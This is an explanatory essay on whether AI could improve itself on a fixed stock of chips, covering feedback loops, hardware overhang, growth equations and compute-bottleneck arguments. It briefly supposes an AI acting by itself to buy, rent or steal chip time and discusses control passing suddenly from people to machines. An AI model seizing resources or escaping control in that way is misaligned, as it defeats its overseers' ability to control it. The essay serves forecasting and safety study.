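# Can AI improve itself without better hardware, and would an AI stuck on poor hardware still be dangerous?

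## Background: two ways an AI could improve itself

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The gains can come from software or from compute. Software here means everything that improves AI other than computing hardware: algorithms, data, training methods, code and the tools around a model. Compute is the amount of calculation that the available chips can perform, and it grows when companies make more chips or better ones.

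Software is faster to change than chips, so how quickly AI could improve itself depends a good deal on whether better software is enough. Suppose no new chips arrived after today and AI systems took over all AI research. Progress might keep accelerating on existing machines, or it might jump ahead for a while and then slow to a crawl until someone built more hardware.

### Good's argument

The classic account of AI self-improvement is the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and its successors could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first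 ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that machines able to design better machines may still not produce an explosion, because ideas become harder to find or some input to the research runs short. For example, suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, that successor designs one that is 5 per cent better, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines would keep improving forever without ever becoming more than 22 per cent better than the first, which is consistent with Good's premises.

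Good also never asked whether the gains would come from software or hardware. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and replied that the machine could still improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". He guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Both remarks are about hardware, and the idea of an explosion in software alone came later.

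### Narrow and wide uses of the term

Cunningham and colleagues credit the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised it in his writing in 2001 and 2008 and may have coined it. Writers have since used it in both broader and narrower senses. The broadest covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly all technology. Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, for example. In the narrowest sense, an AI system must design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use this sense in Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, and say the company has not yet reached that point.

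The term "self-improvement" is used even more loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, lists models that revise their own draft answers, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. Revising a draft doesn't make a model better at writing the next one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose distinction *ReSI* (2026) repeats, reserves the word "recursive" for cases where each new version is better at improving the version after it. This excludes programs that only alter their own code and programs that get better at a task while their learning algorithm stays the same.

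The "self" in "self-improvement" can mislead. A footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that it means only that the process feeds back into itself. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a research operation made up of AI agents, people, automatic tests and data centres can improve recursively even if no program in it ever rewrites its own code. The improvement is recursive if the gains from one round increase the capacity to make gains in the next, even if people still do part of the work. The gains can also extend beyond software. *From AGI to ASI* includes chip designs and manufacturing processes among the things that AI systems might improve for their successors.

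### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, divides the process into three loops. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms and training methods, which developers use to train better AI systems, and these find better algorithms still. In the chip design loop, AI systems do the thinking now done at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Existing factories then produce better chips, which lead to better AI. In the chip production loop, robots take over the physical labour, from mining the raw materials to running the factories, and the number of chips grows.

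| Loop | Work that AI takes over | What has to happen before the gain feeds back | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Changing code, fine-tuning a model, or training a new one | Hours for a change in code; about three months for a new model |
| Chip design | Research at chip designers, manufacturers and toolmakers | Fitting the new technology into factories and printing a stock of chips | Many months |
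| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories | Building new factories | Years |

The delay is the main part of the generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes. In the software loop, this can range from hours to months. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, so hours are a fair measure of the shortest cycle. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say that training a large new model from scratch can take three months or more, though developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without starting again.

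Forethought expects AI to take over the three kinds of work in order of their delays, starting with the shortest. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies have full access to their own workflows, so they can collect the data for automating it. Chip research relies more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass to apprentices. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress. If that order is right, the software loop will close first and also be the fastest. However, AI might shorten the delays, and how fast the hardware loops could run depends on how much it shortens them.

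### Three uses of compute

A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among three jobs, and the effects of a shortage depend on which job it affects.

Training compute is the computation used to make a finished model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that xAI used about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train its model Grok 4.

Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas. Anthropic's speed test is a small example, in which the model repeatedly rewrites the training code, runs it and times it, and every run occupies chips. Real research involves experiments at many scales, and the compute they use adds up. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that companies use most of their research compute before the final run, on trials, synthetic data generation and models that they never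 release. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI used more of its research compute in 2024 for research and experiments than for final training runs.

Inference compute runs finished models. Most of it serves customers, but some runs automated researchers. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents built on its model Claude studied whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute, or about $22 per agent-hour.

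At prices of that order, research labour would be abundant once AI systems reached the level of expert researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that a single leading developer's chips could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, provided the systems cost about as much to run as today's. Experiments are harder to scale up. Suppose a software advance lets the same chips run ten times as many automated researchers. If testing each idea takes as much compute as before, each researcher has a tenth of the former share of experimental compute, and most of the new researchers have to wait to test their ideas. If the advance also cuts the compute needed per experiment to a tenth, each researcher can run as many experiments as before. Much of the dispute over software-only growth is about which of these cases is closer to the truth, so Cunningham and colleagues treat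 training, experimental and inference compute as separate inputs in their model.

### What stays fixed

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for self-sustaining, accelerating AI progress that comes from software alone and makes AI systems dramatically more capable while the stock of chips stays fixed. A company may still move chips from training to experiments, run more copies of a model as each copy needs less compute, and get more capability out of the same amount of training. The acceleration also must not depend on hiring. Cunningham and colleagues give a related definition of self-sustaining acceleration, in which human labour and training compute both stay constant.

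The progress must also be accelerating, so fast but steady progress does not qualify, and neither does a burst that fades. In growth models, this requires the returns to research effort, written r, to be above 1. Eth and Davidson see two main obstacles: a fixed amount of compute limits how many experiments can run at the same time, and each new generation of AI may take months to train.

Researchers define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which equations can describe but no physical machine could sustain. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, so a large but temporary burst could meet their definition.

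The alternative is hardware-bound growth, in which the pace of self-improvement depends on how fast industry can design, make and power more or better chips. Software may improve a great deal, but growth cannot keep accelerating without new chips. Even so, it need not stay slow. Forethought describes one kind of explosion that needs better chip designs as well as better software, and another that also needs new factories. Both would probably start less suddenly than a software explosion, and either could happen even if a software explosion proved impossible.

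### Hardware overhang

A fixed stock of chips can still be far larger than a new program needs. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which, by the time someone writes the software for powerful AI, enough hardware to run many copies already exists and its owners can divert it to that use. One powerful system would then very soon become many.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, worked out what follows from this while examining a forecast by several well-known AI researchers. The forecast was that hardware as powerful as the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that the software for human-level AI would follow within about two more decades. Their reply, which Sandberg (2010) explains plainly in *Why early singularities are softer*, depends on whether the hardware or the software arrives last.

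If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. Any intelligence explosion will at first go no faster than the supply of chips grows. If software is the last requirement, chips will have been improving for years beyond the level needed, so the makers can run many copies, or fast or large ones, as soon as the program works. Sandberg concluded that people who think the software is easy should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while people who think it is hard should expect a late and abrupt one.

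In 2010 Sandberg leaned towards software as the bottleneck, noting that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 with no comparable leap in machine intelligence. The years since then look more like his hardware-limited case, because a good part of developers' progress has come from using more chips. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But training a model takes vastly more calculation than running one copy of it, so the chips a company gathers for training can run a very large number of copies as soon as training ends. This means a kind of overhang exists even where hardware was the limit.

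The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*, he wrote the rate of change in a machine's intelligence as the effort going into improving the machine divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Plentiful hardware lowers the recalcitrance, since a project could grow by orders of magnitude by buying more computers. *Why we need friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) lists overhang and recursive self-improvement as two separate reasons why control might pass from people to machines suddenly. It is right to separate them, because copying a finished program onto spare chips doesn't improve the program. It multiplies the number of AI workers once, which uses up the overhang.

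A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* doubted that much extra hardware would be left to use, because if hardware is cheap and helpful, the project would surely have been using a lot of it already. This is a good objection to the idea of an AI that appears fully formed on a modest computer, but it is weaker when other people own most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Google and Meta owned roughly a third of the world's AI compute. It was unclear whether Google's and Meta's leading AI labs used even half of that third. Chips outside the labs are mostly busy with other work, so a developer, or an AI acting by itself, would have to buy, rent or steal time on them. Still, one developer's compute could rise steeply while the world's stock stayed the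 same.

Would AI research done by AI keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips? And could an AI do great harm while stuck on hardware that is too small, too slow, too power-hungry or of the wrong design for it? These questions can have different answers. Self-improvement might stall at a level where the existing system, in a million copies, is already dangerous. It might also keep accelerating inside one company and produce systems that are excellent at AI research but little use for anything else, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues include in their model.

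## Growth models with a fixed stock of chips

Economists have long modelled how progress in a field depends on the number of people working in it and on how far the field has already come. To model a software intelligence explosion, researchers take one of these models and replace the people with AI systems, whose number depends on how good the software is. The modified model gives a simple test of whether progress on a fixed stock of chips would speed up or die away.

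### The standard equation

Most such models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to study growth in the wider economy. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and E is effective research labour, the amount of useful research being done at a given moment.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work or spend time coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

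The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the field advances. The growth rate of software quality A, meaning its percentage increase per month, is (dA/dt) / A = E^λ / A^β. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, this rate halves each time software quality doubles. This slowdown is called the fishing-out effect because researchers find the easy ideas first.

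With a constant number of human researchers, growth would therefore slow for any β above zero. But if the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, progress can also continue at a steady rate, with the growth rate of A settling at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 1.4, software quality doubles 1.4 times for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

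### Closing the loop

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If a software advance halves the compute needed to run an automated researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, so E = kA, where the constant k depends on the number of chips. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c · A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls and progress fizzles out. If they are equal, growth is exponential at a constant rate. Since r is λ/β, progress accelerates exactly when r is above 1. The number of chips affects only c, so in this model a larger stock makes progress faster but has no influence on whether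 it accelerates.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two outcomes with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two such researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the work grows faster than the workforce. If the second takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continues, all later doublings fit within eight months of the start. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

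An r below 1 rules out sustained acceleration, but it still allows a large burst of progress at a time when AI systems are already very capable. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and software takes one month to double the first time. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing further. With an r of 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

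### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues set λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in the equation, using averages of historical estimates for three areas of AI research. These values make r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress alone takes to double training efficiency.

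For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

Progress would then be ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. Nine doublings, which make software 512 times better, would take about 40 months at today's pace. In the example, they take 17 months.

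The answer depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and assume no jump when millions of automated researchers replace a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson guess that such a workforce might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the same nine doublings would take less than four months.

The doublings shorten so quickly that, under the equation, infinitely many of them fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues don't expect that to happen, because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) estimates how far progress might go first. It gives about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about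 a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, with gains from both more compute and better software. Davidson and Houlden, who built the model behind these figures, call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

### Researchers who help each other

A λ of 1.40 is odd because λ is normally 1 or below in Jones's model. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, so researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. That might be true in a young field, where a few more people bring in fresh ideas, but it is harder to believe when the new researcher is the millionth copy of the same AI system.

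If λ is capped at 1 and β stays at 1.01, r drops to 0.99, so each doubling takes slightly longer than the one before and progress never becomes ten times faster. Software still becomes twice as good about every four and a half months, but after 17 months it is about 14 times better instead of 512 times.

That calculation is a little unfair, because it changes λ and leaves β alone. When research effort and software quality both grow steadily, we can estimate the ratio of λ to β from the data much more precisely than either number separately. If λ is 1 but r is still 1.39, β must be about 0.72. Progress accelerates again, but it takes about 23 months to become ten times faster. With λ at 0.5 and the same r, it takes about 44 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, while how quickly it accelerates depends on λ − β. For a given r above 1, that difference is smaller when researchers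 get in each other's way more.

### Improvement in rounds

In the equation, every small gain in software immediately adds to the research labour that produces the next one. The philosopher Toby Ord objects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that real improvement comes in rounds, each lasting one generation time, because a better system can't help build its successor until the better system is itself finished.

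Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead of the ratio λ/β, so his notation needs converting. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ elsewhere. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3. In the 17-month example, both are about 1.39 because β is so close to 1.

When the exponent is above 1, the continuous equation has a vertical asymptote, so A passes every finite level before some fixed date. Ord shows that this can't happen if the rounds have a fixed length, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If each round adds the square of A, for instance, A grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

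If the rounds can get shorter, an asymptote is possible, but only when two conditions both hold. Ord's "Zeno condition" is that the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. His "boundlessness condition" is that the gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

For example, suppose the first round takes three months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. However many rounds there are, they take less than six months in total. Now suppose instead that the second round takes one half of three months, the third takes one third, the fourth takes one quarter, and so on. These rounds also shrink toward zero, but a hundred of them take nearly 16 months, a million take about 43 months, and the total rises without limit. A system on this second schedule would never reach an asymptote, however large its gains in each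 round, while a fixed gain per round would be enough to reach one on the first schedule.

Generation times probably can't shrink to zero. Ord expects each kind of loop to have some minimum length. He points out that some loops are already very short, since an AI agent can redesign the code around its own model in seconds. But that code is a small part of what makes the agent good at research, and an agent that kept rewriting it without changing the model would soon run out of improvements. Better pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months.

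Ord describes how an explosion could unfold in that case. At first people do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth may settle into a new exponential at machine speed, provided each round improves AI by a constant proportion. Eventually AI approaches some ceiling and progress levels off. Growth would then accelerate only while moving from one steady rate to a much higher one. That is less dramatic than an asymptote, but Ord thinks it could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace never rose further, the world would get a decade of human-paced progress every year.

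### Six training runs

If each training run takes three months, only about six fit back to back in the 17-month example, yet the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. Most of the acceleration would have to happen between training runs, or a single run would have to produce several doublings.

Now suppose everything in the example stays the same, except that the automated researchers improve only when a new model arrives every three months. They keep finding better algorithms in the meantime, but those algorithms don't make them more productive until the next model is ready.

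| Time since full automation | Software improvement if gains feed back at once | Software improvement if gains feed back every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.6-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 12 months | 13-fold | 5-fold |
| 18 months | about 1,900-fold | about 18-fold |

With three-month rounds, progress is only about twice as fast after 18 months as at the start, and it takes about three years to become ten times as fast. It still accelerates, as Ord's analysis implies, so long training runs slow the explosion but don't prevent it.

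The real outcome probably lies between the two columns, because some software gains take effect within hours while others, such as a new architecture, usually need a new training run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far developers could get by improving the same model repeatedly.

Eth and Davidson also reply that better algorithms could shorten the training runs themselves. This would help, but a developer would have to give up some of the improvement in each round to keep shortening the rounds. If its training methods become twice as efficient, for example, it can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time.

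### The core feedback loop

In the models so far, AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general model in which people and AI can work together, so they can ask whether acceleration could begin before full automation. In their model, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles if researchers find a way to reach the same capabilities with half the training compute.

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. They measure each link by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The strength of the loop is the product of the two elasticities. If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms made AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in capability made it find improvements 0.5 per cent faster, the loop would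 have a strength of 0.4.

Existing algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly, by making further improvements easier or harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself, with human labour and compute held constant, when

direct effect + strength of the core feedback loop > 1.

This generalises the earlier test. In the standard equation, the direct effect is 1 − β. Under full automation, with research labour proportional to A, the loop has strength λ. The condition becomes 1 − β + λ > 1, which again means r > 1.

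Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate how strong the loop is now. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI had made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, which Cunningham and colleagues think is too high, the gain would be only about 9 per cent per point. The loop was therefore too weak on average to sustain itself, but they think it has been getting stronger, and an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise.

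The elasticities can change, so an acceleration can begin and then stop. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cuts the cost of that process almost to zero, training becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely, because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than others, particularly the parts where it can check results easily.

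A further loop could push in the other direction. Some algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI rather than to train it. They let the same chips run more automated researchers, who can look for ways to reduce both kinds of compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that this inference loop adds to the core loop. Together the two could produce self-sustaining acceleration even if neither could alone.

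### How many researchers can work at once

In the standard equation, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether the number goes from ten to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. A robot factory that hired every engineer alive still couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers would need time to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

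Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, if a fraction s of a job has to happen one step after another, no number of workers can do the whole job more than 1/s times as fast as one worker. If 1 per cent of a research project is sequential, a million researchers can finish it at most 100 times as fast as one. In the standard equation, they would be 1,000 times as fast even with λ as low as 0.5. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents.

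Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has sequential parts. First, many experiments and training runs consist of calculations that depend on earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but don't necessarily make each one finish sooner. Second, researchers have to divide the work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. If two teams independently discover the same algorithm, the second discovery adds almost nothing.

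The limit can rise over time. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents or a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory together. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. If this technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

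The standard equation gives a rough idea of how fast the number of researchers who can usefully work at once must grow for progress to accelerate. Suppose this number limits progress and doubles p times for each doubling of software quality. Progress then accelerates only if p × λ is greater than β. With Chan and colleagues' values, p would have to be above about 0.72. With the same β but λ capped at 1, p would have to be slightly above 1.

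Nobody has measured p well. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. He also lists reasons AI researchers might do better than the same number of people. They can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and each of them could become more intelligent over time. Developers might also make them think in more varied ways, although copies of one model currently tend to share blind spots. Trammell concludes that automation would still probably cause a technological explosion, but that we can't tell from past growth rates alone when, or whether, it would happen.

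### Efficiency and intelligence

All of these results have the form "if λ is greater than β, progress accelerates". The algebra can't establish that λ is greater than β, or that it would stay greater as AI systems improved. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked such equations against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion.

Watching an explosion begin also might not reveal whether growth is heading towards an asymptote. Ord imagines a measure of AI ability that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach an asymptote, even though the first three months look like the start of a run towards one.

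It is also unclear whether A should measure the efficiency of running AI or of training it. Better software most clearly adds research labour if A measures running efficiency, because halving the computation each AI researcher needs doubles the number that the same chips can run. However, the historical estimates of r mostly concern training efficiency, and more efficient training produces more capable researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency has the same effect as doubling the workforce, though they call this assumption questionable. It could overstate the benefit of better training, but it could also understate it, since a vast number of mediocre researchers might never match one genius.

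Turning A into abilities takes a lot of guesswork. Davidson and Houlden quote an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a million-fold improvement in software would do. A company that starts with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end up with 30 million systems that are much more capable than top experts and think 120 times as fast. The equation gives only the factor of a million, so Greenblatt had to judge how it would divide between more copies, faster thinking and greater intelligence.

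Ord says that such models describe an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", and that nobody has yet modelled an explosion in intelligence itself. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work directly on becoming more intelligent. But even unlimited efficiency might not make an AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems where a computer can check the answer. In areas without such checks, performance might level off however much effective compute the AI had.

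## Growth models in which progress needs more chips

In the models so far, research labour is the only input, and in most of them more labour always helps. But much of AI research is trial and error, which takes chips. Researchers can rarely predict whether a new training method will improve a large model without testing it. A million automated researchers with no chips for experiments would propose many ideas but learn little about which ones work. This is the compute bottleneck objection to a software intelligence explosion.

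In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson sets out the sceptics' case before rejecting it. The sceptics accept that clever researchers could speed up progress for a while by wasting less compute, but argue that they would eventually be getting as much as they could from every chip. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so each further improvement would need more experiments, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down.

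### Labour and compute as separate inputs

Economists describe inputs that can partly replace each other with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. If compute and labour have equal weight in AI research, it is

Y = [½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here K is experimental compute, L is research labour and Y is the research effort they produce together. All three start at 1.

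The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If chips become 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of chips to researchers by σ per cent. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With K fixed at 1, research effort can't rise above 2^(−1/ρ).

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the cap is 2, so unlimited labour can at most double research effort. At σ of about 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the cap is 32. At σ = 1, the function becomes the square root of K × L, which has no cap, although a hundred times as much labour gives only ten times the effort.

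| Research labour | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ ≈ 0.83 | Effort at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times as much | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No cap |

The figures for σ = 0.5 are the same as Amdahl's law gives for a job that is half sequential.

Software wouldn't keep improving at the capped speed. Suppose σ is 0.83 and unlimited researchers arrive at once, so that software starts improving 32 times as fast as today. If λ and β are both 1, the growth rate halves with each doubling of software quality and returns to today's rate after five doublings. Those five doublings take about six months, compared with 22 months at today's doubling time of 4.5 months. After that, progress is slower than today and keeps slowing.

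Epoch AI raised the objection using a σ of 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing, and concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson wasn't sure where the tenfold figure came from, but the same calculation may explain it. At that σ the cap is between five and six, so the explosion ends once software is five or six times better.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu put the CES function into the standard growth equation and work out when progress accelerates. If σ is above 1, the old test still applies, so r must be above 1. If σ is 1, better software increases only labour, so if labour and compute have equal weights, λ/2 must be greater than β. This means r must be above 2, if r is measured with labour and compute growing together. If σ is below 1, research effort is capped, so progress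 accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. A fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

### Getting more evidence from the same chips

In several of his replies, Davidson argues that abundant labour would let researchers get more evidence from the same chips. They could test ideas on smaller models, plan each test more carefully, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and make all their code run faster. Davidson points out that a washing machine factory has no real equivalent of running smaller experiments. But many of these savings can be made only once. A company that learns to stop hopeless tests halfway through can run up to twice as many tests on its chips, and it can't repeat that gain later.

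Better extrapolation from small experiments might keep speeding up progress for longer. If researchers can predict how a method will work in the largest models from runs a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu model this and find that a fixed gain doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion happens, because it raises the cap without removing it. To keep accelerating, researchers would have to learn from ever smaller fractions of the largest run, such as a thousandth, then a millionth, then a billionth. Small tests would also miss scale-dependent improvements, which help mainly when a lot of compute is used.

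A stronger reply is that tests need less compute as software improves. If better software halves the compute needed to train and run a model of a given ability, both inputs to the CES function double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, the same condition as with no bottleneck.

A sceptic can answer that researchers need to experiment on models close to the best available, and the best models keep getting bigger or better. Whitfill and Wu include this in a second version of their growth model, where the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by the compute used in a full training run. Better algorithms don't raise this number, because they improve the experimental models and the best model in the same proportion.

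Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. The world can therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it once could, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against a strict limit but weaker evidence against a partial one, because the number of researchers rose over the same years and may have made up for the lost experiments. A leading company that bought chips faster than everyone else also may not have lost many near-frontier experiments. Using data from four AI companies, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at well above 1 when they count raw compute and at about zero when they count near-frontier experiments, so the data don't settle the matter.

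The truth may lie between the two versions. Suppose σ is below 1 and the number of useful experiments doubles q times for each doubling of software quality. If q is less than 1, experiments become the scarcer input, and progress accelerates only if q × λ is greater than β. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, q has to be above about 0.72, so the compute needed per experiment can fall only somewhat more slowly than the compute needed per AI researcher.

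### Research that needs few experiments

Davidson's highest-ranked reply is that some ways of improving AI need few large experiments. For example, developers can improve the tools around a model or have the model produce data for its own further training. In a CES function with σ below 1, the scarcest input limits output. Davidson suggests that AI research may work differently, so that one workable method is enough for progress even if a lack of compute blocks all the others.

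To get far without more chips, an AI would have to keep finding ways to improve that don't need them. Improvements to its tools soon run out if the model stays the same, and producing training data also uses chips.

In principle, labour could replace compute altogether. Davidson mentions a toy example in which an unlimited number of AI systems work through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning instead of running the experiment. He doesn't consider it practical. It also wouldn't help if the stock of chips were fixed, because the AI systems run on chips themselves and would use far more computation than the experiment they replaced.

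### Values of σ from other industries

Davidson also doubts that estimates of σ from the wider economy apply to AI research. The estimates he has heard of range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies caps between about 2 and 100. They typically come from studies in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of two. Using them to predict the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour extends the formula far beyond the range anyone has checked.

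The studies also measured the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times.

These are good reasons to distrust the borrowed numbers, but they don't all favour a higher σ. A formula extrapolated that far could be wrong in either direction. A cleverer researcher can choose better experiments, but one who only thinks 30 times as fast still has to wait for each run to finish.

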